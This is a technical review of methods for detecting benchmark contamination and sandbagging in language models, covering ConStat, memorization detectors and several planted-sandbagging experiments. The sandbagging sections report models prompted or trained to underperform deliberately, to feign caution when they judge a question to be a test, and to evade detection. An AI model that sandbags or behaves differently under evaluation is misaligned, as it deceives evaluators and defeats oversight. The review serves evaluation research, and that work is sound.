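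The team uses the bootstrap to judge whether an excess could be due to chance. It repeatedly resamples the reference models and the questions with replacement, refits the curve, and recalculates the excess. The spread of the results gives a lower bound on the excess. For example, if the excess averages 8 points and 95% of the recalculated values are below 12, the 95% lower bound is 2 × 8 − 12 = 4 points.

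Dekoninck and colleagues checked the p-values on simulated uncontaminated models, running each scenario 1,000 times. Comparing raw scores caused false alarms when one benchmark was easier than the other, and comparing standardized scores caused them when the relation between the benchmarks was curved. ConStat's p-values stayed reliable in both cases.

However, each simulated honest model had exactly the same quality on both benchmarks, which real models rarely do. The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about where the curve lies, but not for the ordinary scatter of individual models around it. With enough reference models and questions, even an honest model's slight strength on one benchmark would become statistically significant.

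### Three kinds of reference benchmark

The meaning of an excess depends on the benchmark used for comparison. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds:

- Rephrased questions have the same content in different words. An excess over these suggests that the model memorized the exact wording.
- New questions of the same type show whether the gain is confined to the particular questions in the benchmark. The team had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 for each benchmark.
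- A different benchmark for the same task shows whether the gain is confined to one style of test. For GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, they used MathQA.

The team considers the last kind of excess the least serious and the hardest to interpret, because two benchmarks for the same task always differ in other ways.

### Seventy models trained on the test

For the controlled test, the team trained 70 models, starting from Llama-2-Instruct-7B and Microsoft's small model Phi-2. They trained each model on half of one of four benchmarks: GSM8K, the science test ARC-Challenge, the common-sense test HellaSwag or the general knowledge test MMLU. The gap between a model's scores on the two halves measured the true inflation. The team varied the strength and length of the training, the share of test questions in the training data, and whether the questions kept their original wording.

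The team excluded nine models because their training had ended at an unstable moment. Of the other 61, 46 had trained on the original wording and 15 on rewordings. Comparison with rephrased questions detected 89% of the 46. Comparison with new questions detected all but one of the 61 (98%). The estimated inflation closely tracked the true inflation, with an r² of 0.94.

The GSM8K models show where each comparison works. All figures are in percentage points.

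| Model and training | True inflation | Excess over rephrased questions | Excess over new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, original wording | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama-2, reworded questions | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-2, one pass through the data | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, one pass, mixed with ordinary training data | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-2, low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

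The second row shows that a test with rephrased questions can fail to detect contamination. Training on rewordings inflated the model's score by 50 points, but the model did slightly better on the rephrased test than expected from its original score, so that comparison did not flag it. The comparison with new questions flagged it easily. The model in the last row is the only one that neither comparison flagged.

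For 17 of the 18 GSM8K models, the estimate from new questions was higher than the measured inflation, by about 4 points on average. One possible reason is that training on half the benchmark also helped a little with the other half, which would make the measured inflation too low.

This experiment can't provide a false-positive rate for the comparison with new questions, because all 61 models had trained on test questions in some form. The conditions also favored the method, since each model had trained on a single benchmark and the reference questions were untouched.

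### ConStat on released models

Dekoninck and colleagues then applied the test to models that were popular in 2024. They began with the reference models, leaving each out of the reference set in turn and correcting for the number of tests. None had a significant excess over rephrased questions. Three had one over new questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
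| Llama-3-70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | HellaSwag | 86.5 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-Instruct-70B | HellaSwag | 85.6 | 3.6 |

Meta, which makes Llama, had reported contamination for the last of these. The team removed Mistral-7B from the reference set but kept the two Llama models, because a reference model with inflated scores makes the test less likely to flag other models. Among models outside the reference set, Yi-34B had an excess of 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.5 on HellaSwag.

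The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had larger excesses. Compared with new questions, each had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K. Compared with different benchmarks, the excess was about 30 points on GSM8K, 22 on ARC-Challenge and 12 to 13 on HellaSwag. The team suggests that selection could be responsible. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and people who merge existing models often choose the settings that give the best benchmark scores. Such selection can produce the same pattern as training on the test, so a large excess doesn't identify the cause.

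Phi-2 is a doubtful case because the two tests being compared had different formats. It scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 39 points more than its MathQA score predicted, with a p-value below 0.01%, making this statistically one of the strongest findings in the paper. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before answering, whereas the MathQA test required a single token naming the chosen option. Phi-2 is small and its training emphasized reasoning, so the team suspects that it needed to write out its reasoning to work out the answers.

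The other comparisons fit this explanation. If Phi-2 had memorized answers, it should have scored higher on the original GSM8K questions than on rephrased or new ones, but neither difference was significant. Several other small models had the same large gap, including StableLM-2-Zephyr-3B, at 49 points. Heavy training on GSM8K-style problems could have contributed, since it would also help with new questions of that style. The p-value shows only that the gap is real, so the auditor still has to find out what else differs between the two tests.

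Testing many models can produce small excesses by chance. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on its own mathematics problems and on rephrased versions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6, which would be significant in a single test. But among 12 uncontaminated models, at least one would deviate that much in either direction about a quarter of the time. The result was not significant after correction for the number of models.

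### When the gain spreads to new questions

New questions worked best in the 2024 experiment because training on GSM8K questions helped much less with questions the model hadn't seen. That difference is smaller on some other benchmarks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or a different setting.

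Researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half of the test. Exact copies and semantic duplicates had similar effects. Training on texts that were only similar in topic barely changed the score, so the gain came from the duplicated problems, not from general exposure to the subject.

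The gain did not appear on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, but that test may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. The model scored only 28% on it, against about 24% for random guessing. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other half.

If Spiesberger and colleagues are right, comparing scores on the original and new MuSR questions wouldn't reveal the contamination, because the contaminated model does equally well on both. The table shows the expected result of each comparison. The last row is an inference from their results, since they didn't run ConStat.

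| The model trained on | Rephrased questions | New questions of the same type | Different benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact questions, with little gain on others | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Reworded questions, with little gain on others | No excess | Excess | Excess |
| Duplicates that raise the whole benchmark | No excess | No excess | Excess |

Only the comparison with a different benchmark detects all three, but it also gave the doubtful result for Phi-2. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a reference benchmark with the same answer format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicts correlations better than a shared concept, which is another reason to match the formats.

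Even a small share of duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in the Olmo training data were semantic duplicates of test questions. When they mixed in artificial duplicates at that rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. It is debatable whether such a gain is false. The model has learned something, since it can solve new MuSR problems, but its score is misleading if readers take it as a measure of general reasoning.

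### Detectors that look for memorized questions

Other methods look for signs that a model was trained on particular text. They don't need reference models, but many need the model's token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Companies often don't provide these for closed models.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, planted leaks in four open models. For each model and benchmark, they chose 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and tried to tell the two groups apart in three ways:

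- The permutation test rearranges the answer options and checks whether the model finds the original order most probable.
- The n-gram test asks the model to write out an answer option and compares the result with the real one.
- The half-question test keeps only the last seven words of the question and checks whether the model still picks the right answer.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines catches and false alarms into one score and is also used by R-Judge. The permutation test scored 78% to 96%, and the n-gram test 82% to 100%. The half-question test scored 51% to 71%, which is very poor, because calling every question leaked would score 67%. The other two tests may do worse on ordinary leaks, since a web page with test questions might enter the training data only once or twice.

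Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, test a whole dataset at once. They measure the probability the model assigns to each item, then measure it again with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually raises the probability of unfamiliar data, but it tells the model little about memorized data and can disrupt recall, so the probability often falls. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls.

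Across 13 models with known training data, a dataset the model had trained on had a 99.9% chance of getting a higher contamination score than one it hadn't, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. The score also rose above 90% whenever Zawalski and colleagues deliberately trained a model on a dataset. However, after training on part of MMLU, a model also got a high score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They caution that a high score doesn't prove the dataset itself was in the training data, because closely related data can have the same effect.

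An auditor with access to the training data can search it directly, but simple searches miss rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filters described in recent model releases, along with standard alternatives, on the semantic duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a programming test, and 0.6% for MBPP, a test of simple Python tasks.

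A benchmark's creators can also make contamination easier to detect by watermarking the benchmark before release. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) puts a hidden statistical pattern into the wording of the questions and later tests whether a model has learned it. When the benchmark was deliberately included in training data, detection was easier with a stronger watermark and with more repetitions of the benchmark. The method doesn't work for benchmarks already released without a watermark.

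| Method | What the auditor needs | Result with planted contamination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConStat | Answers to two sets of questions, from the suspect and about 20 reference models | 89% of models detected with rephrased questions, 98% with new ones |
| Permutation test | Token probabilities | F1 of 78% to 96% |
| N-gram test | Generated text | F1 of 82% to 100% |
| Half-question test | Answers | F1 of 51% to 71% |
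| Zawalski and colleagues' test | Token probabilities | 99.9% chance of ranking a seen dataset above an unseen one |
| Search of training data | Training data | At most 6.5% of semantic duplicates removed by one method |

The results in the last column aren't comparable, because the studies planted different leaks and some methods test for leaks in single questions while others test whole datasets or models. Dekoninck and colleagues made the fairest direct comparison by running five older memorization detectors on their own 61 models. The best detector caught 85% of the models trained on the original wording, and the best on the full set caught 71%. These detectors had thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean, which a real auditor would not have. The only detector that needed no such tuning caught 22% and 16%, respectively.

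*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only a model's answers, but did not test it on planted leaks, so its error rates are unknown. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later training can weaken the signs that memorization detectors rely on while the scores stay inflated.

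Memorization detectors and score comparisons therefore work best together. Evidence of memorization can explain an unexpectedly high score that might otherwise be attributed to a model's specialty or the test's format, and a score comparison can show whether the memorization affected the score.

### One inflated column in a score matrix

ConStat compares two benchmarks that the auditor chooses. In a large score matrix, contamination might also show up as a benchmark that the others no longer predict well. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) simulated this while studying how to choose a few benchmarks that represent many. Smola took real score matrices, raised the scores of a random 10% or 30% of models on one benchmark by 10% or 20% of its range, and recalculated the correlations.

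One of the matrices held 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The inflated subject was "miscellaneous". Before the inflation, the other 56 subjects explained 99% of its variance, and it was the last subject picked by a selection method that repeatedly picks the subject that those already chosen predict worst. With 30% of models inflated by 20% of the range, "miscellaneous" moved up to a median of tenth place over 20 random draws.

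If a randomly chosen share q of models gains c points, the inflation adds variation with a standard deviation of c√(q(1 − q)). For 30% of models and 20 points, this is 9.2 points. Suppose the uninflated scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the other benchmarks predict them perfectly. Those benchmarks then explain only 15² / (15² + 9.2²), or 73%, of the variance in the inflated scores. If 10% of models gain 10 points, they still explain 96%. If every model gains the same amount, q is 1 and the added variation is zero, so the correlations don't change.

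This result doesn't identify which models are contaminated. To find them, an auditor would have to look at the residuals on the benchmark that had become hard to predict. In the 30% example, refitting would raise every model's predicted score by about 6 points, so uncontaminated models would score about 6 points below their predictions and contaminated ones about 14 points above. The simulation is also simpler than real contamination, since it gave every affected model the same bonus regardless of ability, with results capped at the maximum score.

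### Training on six benchmarks at once

The hardest case for score comparisons is a model trained on all the benchmarks being compared. Wang, Li and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean reasoning examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, for a total of 13,735 examples. The first copy scored 42.5% on average and the second 53.3%.

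The table also includes a third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the researchers tested before contaminating it. GPQA Diamond tests science, and the other five tests are mostly mathematics.

| Benchmark | 15,000 clean examples | Clean examples and the six benchmarks | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 million clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
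| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7 | 59.1 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 61.2 |

The contaminated model's average lies between those of the clean models, so it would not attract attention, but its pattern of scores across benchmarks might. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has almost the same average, but the contaminated model scores 10 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 14 points lower on both AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The researchers also tested two other models before contaminating them. The contaminated model scores higher than all five of these presumably clean models on GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math, and it ties for the lowest score on AMC 2023.

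A check among the six benchmarks would therefore probably find something odd, but five reference models are too few to say how odd. They are also too few to calculate the Mahalanobis distance across six benchmarks. Some of the tests are very short, so the 14-point gaps amount to about four of the 30 questions on an AIME and about six of the 40 on AMC 2023.

The check could also mislead the auditor. The model had trained on GPQA Diamond, Minerva Math and AMC 2023, but the residuals would make the first two look inflated and AMC 2023 look suspiciously low. Because the training raised most of the scores used for prediction, a benchmark that gained nothing falls below its predicted score and looks like a weakness. An auditor might conclude that the model had a real strength in science, or that it was sandbagging on competition mathematics.

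The profile looks odd only because the gains were uneven, ranging from 0 points on AMC 2023 to 18 on AIME 2025. Uneven gains may be common. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), mild contamination raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 8 points on GSM8K and by 54 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents. But a developer trying to avoid detection could repeat some benchmarks more often than others in training until the profile matched that of a stronger ordinary model.

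A benchmark outside the six would be a better test. If contamination raised only the six scores, the contaminated model should do about as well on this benchmark as the copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, but a prediction based on its six inflated scores would be closer to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's result.

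## Experiments with planted sandbagging

New questions do little to expose sandbagging, so researchers who plant it in models have looked for signs of it in the answers. They succeeded most clearly with models that changed their behavior on only some of the questions.

### Feigned caution on HarmBench

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues planted the sandbagging with a system prompt that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In uniform runs, the model was to be cautious on every request; in targeted runs, only in its weakest category of harm; and in triggered runs, only when a trigger phrase appeared. The team wrote three versions of the instruction: a plain one, one with a persona for the model to adopt, and one with an incentive.

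The models then answered 196 HarmBench requests. The auditor had the difficulty and discrimination of each item, but no earlier results from the suspect model and no labels showing which runs were sandbagging. A run counted as suspicious if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, the cutoff that flags 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

| Wording | Targeted runs flagged | Triggered runs flagged | Uniform runs flagged |
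| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Since a refusal counts as a pass, a model that refuses everything in its weakest category passes items it would normally fail, while still failing easier items in other categories. That pattern is unlikely at any single level of ability. A model that is equally cautious in every category gets a higher ability estimate, and its answers look normal for that estimate.

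With about ten runs per condition, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for 10 out of 10 extends down to 69%. For the pooled results, the intervals are about 74% to 98% for targeted runs, 83% to nearly 100% for triggered runs and 19% to 55% for uniform runs. These intervals assume that the runs are independent, and would be too narrow if the same models appeared under several wordings.

The pooled uniform rate also hides a large difference between wordings. Person-fit flagged 7 of 10 uniform runs with the incentive wording but only 4 of 21 with the other two. If wording made no difference, the incentive runs would be flagged at least this often only about 1% of the time. The team doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the incentive made models unevenly cautious, which would make a uniform run look more like a targeted one.

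A shorter test, with 100 items and the plain wording, worked about as well. Person-fit flagged all 11 targeted runs and 1 of the 11 uniform ones. Adding more questions of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem with uniform caution.

### Comparing a model with its own past

To detect uniform caution, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated the model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. They flagged the model if the two estimates differed by more than the smallest gap a 40-item test can resolve at that level of ability. They calculated this gap from how often such a test confuses pairs of ordinary models.

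Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the θ scale, and by as much as 3.94. If a model had an even chance of refusing a request with a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1.69 would increase that chance to 84%. Targeted and triggered caution raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35, which would increase the same chance to 59% at most. With 40 items like this one, the standard error of the new estimate would be about 0.32. The median uniform shift would be more than five standard errors, while the smaller shifts would be too small to distinguish from noise.

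The ability-shift test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all 17 plain and persona runs that the person-fit test missed. When the team counted a run as flagged if either test flagged it, they caught 94% to 97% of the runs in each group (uniform, targeted and triggered).

They don't report a false-positive rate for the ability-shift test or for the combination. The combination flags everything that person-fit flags, so its rate is at least 10%. If the ability-shift test wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary models, independently of person-fit, the combined rate would be

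1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

If it wrongly flagged 10%, the combined rate would be 19%. Part of the improvement over person-fit alone may therefore come from accepting more false alarms. A fair comparison would loosen the person-fit cutoff until both procedures flagged the same share of ordinary models.

An ability shift can also have an innocent cause. In the same study, the results of one model offered through an online service changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items within two months, when ordinary variation was expected to change about 2%. The provider might have updated the model or changed the software that runs it. The ability-shift test can detect such a change without identifying its cause.

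The test also requires an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, which a new model doesn't have. If a model has feigned caution since its first evaluation, its results will match its earlier estimate and the test will not detect the feigning.

### From caution to hidden ability

Feigning caution raises a model's HarmBench score, whereas hiding knowledge lowers its capability score. A model that suddenly refuses everything in one category statistically resembles one that has memorized the answers to part of a test, or one trained to refuse one kind of request. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence that person-fit could detect narrow safety training within a benchmark, though the researchers didn't train any models that way.

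The method could also work in the opposite direction, because l_z counts surprising failures as well as surprising passes. A model that failed every virology question while answering harder questions in the rest of biology should get a low l_z. But the HarmBench experiment doesn't show how often person-fit would detect this. A model hiding an ability can also choose which questions to miss, and the instructed models had little reason to do that.

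The triggered runs may overstate how well person-fit works on models that recognize tests. Person-fit detected these runs because the model was cautious on some items and behaved normally on others. A model that recognized the whole benchmark as a test would be cautious throughout, so its answers would resemble those in the uniform runs, which person-fit mostly missed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that prompted models may be easier to catch than scheming models, which could vary their answers more. They add that the experiments don't show whether the tests would detect a model trained specifically to evade them.

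### Checks on capability tests

Other experiments asked models to hide what they knew. These experiments involved several kinds of comparison, and only one used a correlation across items.

| Check | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Below-chance score | The total score with the score expected from guessing |
| Answer positions | How often the model chooses each option letter |
| Difficulty correlation | Correct and incorrect answers with the difficulty of the items |
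| Cross-context consistency | Answers to several wordings of one question |
| Formal and casual questions | Accuracy on two versions of the same questions |

### Scores that stayed above chance

Cacioli tested whether three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, physics, law, psychology and economics, from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question.

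Each model answered every question under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 answers:

- In the honest condition, the prompt simply asked for an answer.
- In the sandbagging condition, it told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker.
- In the adversarial condition, it described a high-stakes test with close scrutiny of errors but didn't ask for a poor performance. This controlled for the threatening tone.
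- In the last condition, it told the model to answer like a struggling student, to disagree with the consensus, or to choose the option least likely to be correct. Each of these instructions applied to about a third of the questions.

Guessing would give a score of 10%. After a correction for testing twelve combinations of model and subject, a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as below chance. The lowest score in the sandbagging condition was 15.6%, for Llama in law, well above that threshold. No score fell below chance in the honest or adversarial conditions either, so the check produced no false alarms.

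Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They gave the same answer as in the honest condition on 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama complied much more. It gave wrong answers to 35–70% of the questions it had answered correctly in the honest condition, but its total scores remained above chance.

When the models were told to choose the least likely option, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4%, and Phi scored 3.0% in both psychology and economics. Both models could avoid right answers when the instruction specified how to choose a wrong one, but they didn't do so when told only to underperform. Llama stayed above 10% under every instruction. A below-chance score would therefore have been evidence of sandbagging, but an auditor could have concluded almost nothing from the absence of one.

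### A preference for certain letters

Llama had underperformed partly by favoring certain letters. In the sandbagging condition, it chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%. This raised its accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E by 32.7 percentage points compared with the honest condition. Its accuracy was 22.7 points lower on those whose right answer was A.

The cause might have been the order of the options in MMLU-Pro rather than the letters. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on the same 2,000 questions by rotating each question's ten options by a random number of places. The three models answered the original and rotated versions, both honestly and under instructions to underperform.

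A statistic called normalized entropy measures how evenly a model uses the letters. If p is the share of answers that go to a letter, it is

H = −Σ p ln p / ln 10, summed over the ten letters.

H is 1 if the model chooses every letter equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. With the original order, Llama's H fell from 0.972 in the honest condition to 0.681 in the sandbagging condition. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, a score that, taken alone, could have come from a weaker model answering honestly.

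When Llama was underperforming, rotating the options barely changed its preference for E, which it chose for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% in the rotated order. Rotation changed each model's honest accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results support the conclusion that the preference came from Llama's response to the instruction, not from the order of the options.

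The results for individual questions were less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance that if Llama was choosing by position, at least half its answers should keep the same letter after the options were rotated. Only 37.3% did, while 19.7% moved with the text of the original choice and 43.0% did neither. The main result was ambiguous by the study's rule.

Llama's answers also seem to have depended partly on the content of the options. Two answers drawn independently from its letter preferences would match about 31% of the time, not far below the observed 37.3%. Answers would follow the moved text about 8% of the time by chance, but they did so more than twice as often. When the right answer was E in the rotated questions, Llama was right 72.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that chose E half the time regardless of content.

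An auditor can measure letter preferences easily, without access to the model's internal workings. But the signal appeared in only one of the three models, because the other two hardly complied. Cacioli notes that the check's false-positive rate is unknown, since other kinds of high-pressure prompts might make an honest model favor certain letters. The check also can't detect a model that chooses its wrong answers by content and spreads them evenly over the letters.

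### Difficulty and correctness

A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), added a check that does use a correlation across items. It gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,000 questions with six different instructions to do badly. For each instruction, it calculated the rank correlation between an item's difficulty and whether the model answered it correctly. A clearly negative correlation means the model still does worse on harder items, so the content of the questions still affects its answers. A correlation near zero means difficulty has little relation to which items the model gets right.

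Each cell gives the value for Llama-3-8B, then the value for Llama-3.1-8B. Their honest accuracies were 38.4% and 40.8%.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Normalized entropy | Difficulty correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do badly, with no details | 29.9%, 32.6% | 0.92, 0.92 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7%, 22.3% | 0.70, 0.60 | −0.37, −0.36 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2%, 18.5% | 0.53, 0.50 | −0.18, −0.29 |
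| Invert the answer | 13.5%, 18.2% | 0.86, 0.84 | −0.12, −0.27 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9%, 12.8% | 0.01, 0.20 | +0.07, −0.01 |
| Choose the least likely answer | 16.9%, 18.4% | 0.80, 0.62 | −0.17, −0.22 |

The models scored close to chance when told to find and avoid the right answer, although this instruction should have been ideal for producing below-chance scores. They chose option I for 99.9% and 87.4% of the questions, and they always chose I when the prompt specified the answer format but contained no question. These small models seem to have defaulted to one letter when the task required two steps. Larger models might be able to follow the instruction.

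Cacioli compared the difficulty correlation with a screen that flagged a model if its normalized entropy was below 0.90 and it chose one letter for more than 40% of its answers. For each model, the two checks agreed on only three of the six instructions. For example, when told to deliberately underperform, both models strongly favored one letter but still did better on easier questions. A model's knowledge can therefore still affect its answers when it uses a crude strategy such as favoring one letter.

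The study's measure of difficulty limits how useful the correlation is for detecting sandbagging. The study counted an item as difficult if the same model had answered it incorrectly in the honest condition. Each model answered each item only once, so difficulty was either 0 or 1, and the correlation mainly measured whether correct answers stayed correct under the new instruction. An auditor of a real sandbagging model wouldn't have those honest answers, but could instead use item difficulties estimated from other models, as in the HarmBench audit.

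Even then, a nonzero correlation wouldn't show that a model was honest. Under the vaguest instruction, both models lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy but used the answer letters fairly evenly and kept a strong difficulty correlation, so neither check would have flagged them. An auditor would need to know what correlation to expect from an honest model with the same lower accuracy, which is closer to what l_z measures. Cacioli did not calculate l_z or include genuinely weaker models for comparison.

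### Different wordings of one question

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues use a different method, cross-context consistency (C³). It assumes that a model with a real knowledge gap will be confused in much the same way however the question is worded. A model that is pretending has to decide how to appear weak each time, and those decisions may not match.

*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) describes a simple version of the method. The auditor asks several paraphrases of a question and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine distance is

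d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and increases as they diverge. The suspicion score is the average distance. The method doesn't need training examples or access to the model's internal workings. Lin and colleagues tested it on models instructed to sandbag and on models trained to sandbag, and report that it still gave a signal where other methods based only on a model's outputs failed.

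Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in a companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a false-positive rate of 5%. They describe the problem as still open.

The same study shows how easily a detector can appear to catch deception when it doesn't. The researchers trained a text classifier to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. It caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% interval: 82% to 94%) when the data mixed different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model. The classifier had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, and it could tell models apart even when all of them were honest.

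Lin and colleagues found a related problem with using a trusted model to judge whether an answer is suspicious. Its suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so it tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. A model that really was weak would therefore tend to get higher suspicion ratings. They recommend comparing honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking that the detector doesn't separate one honest model from another.

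The HarmBench audit should also meet this standard. Its false-positive rate comes from the 171 ordinary models as a group. It should include an l_z for each model instructed to sandbag, measured without those instructions. If several of these models were already below the cutoff, person-fit would deserve less credit for detecting their feigned caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report this comparison.

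Cross-context consistency checks can also produce false alarms, because honest answers can change with the wording, as Jo and Wilson found, and a model that is unsure of an answer might guess differently each time. But a sandbagging model that gave the same poor answer to every paraphrase would look consistent. The 5% false-positive rate accounts for wording effects only to the extent that the honest models in the experiment showed them.

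### Formal and casual questions

*Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses two versions of each question to separate a model's behavior on tests from its behavior in ordinary use. The questions are adapted from multiple-choice items in the biosecurity part of WMDP. One version is formal and looks like part of an evaluation, while the other is casual and imitates an ordinary user's spelling and punctuation. Both are open-ended, because even casually worded questions looked like tests to the models if they came with answer options.

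The experiment tested three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in five trials of 200 questions each. In two trials, one with the formal questions and one with the casual questions, the models received no special instructions. In the other three, a system prompt told them to answer incorrectly if a question looked like part of a lab's pre-deployment test, and correctly if it looked like a real user's question. One of these three trials used the formal questions, one used the casual questions, and one used the casual questions with a statement that they were part of an evaluation.

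With the sandbagging prompt, accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal questions than on the casual ones for all three models. Without it, the gap was negligible by comparison, so the formal wording wasn't just harder to understand. Adding a statement that the casual questions were part of an evaluation also lowered accuracy by at least 50%, which showed that the models were following the instruction and hadn't generally assumed the casual questions were tests. GPT-5.2 answered the casual questions equally well with and without the sandbagging prompt.

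This comparison has a statistical advantage over comparing different benchmarks. The two versions test the same knowledge, so if a model isn't sandbagging, its accuracy on one should closely predict its accuracy on the other. The auditor therefore doesn't need a large group of reference models to see that a gap of 50% is unusual. But even with 200 questions in each version, the standard error of the gap can be as large as 5 percentage points if the results are treated as independent, so sandbagging of only 5 or 10 points could go unnoticed.

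The experiment also favored the method, because the system prompt told the models to respond to the difference that the two versions were designed to create. A model with its own reasons for sandbagging might treat every question about biological weapons as a possible test, and so have low accuracy on both versions. The accuracy figures also exclude refusals, so if a model refused different questions in the formal and casual trials, its two figures would cover different sets of questions.

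Most of these experiments used prompts to induce sandbagging, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, used trained models. A blinded team classified only one of the five models correctly, then two when it was allowed to train them. Five models are too small a sample to estimate detection rates.

### Scores on other benchmarks

None of these experiments planted sandbagging on one capability benchmark and then tried to detect it from the model's scores on others, but the answer-position study gives a rough idea of how large the signal might be. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 16.3 percentage points when it sandbagged. In the earlier worked example, predictions from a related benchmark were typically off by about 7 points. A model that had scored exactly as predicted before the drop would therefore now score below its prediction by about 2.3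 times the typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, about 1% of honest models would fall that far below their predicted scores.

That calculation assumes Llama would not sandbag on the related benchmark. It also uses the only model of the three that clearly followed the instruction. With the same instruction, Phi lost 2.5 points and Qwen lost 1.3, and both drops would be too small to distinguish from an error of 7 points.

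## What score profiles have shown about released models

Outsiders seldom know what a developer trained a released model on, so they can rarely confirm what caused an odd score profile. Even so, several analyses have found scores that look inflated. The strongest evidence is something that greater ability wouldn't produce, such as agreement with a wrong answer.

### Agreement with wrong answers

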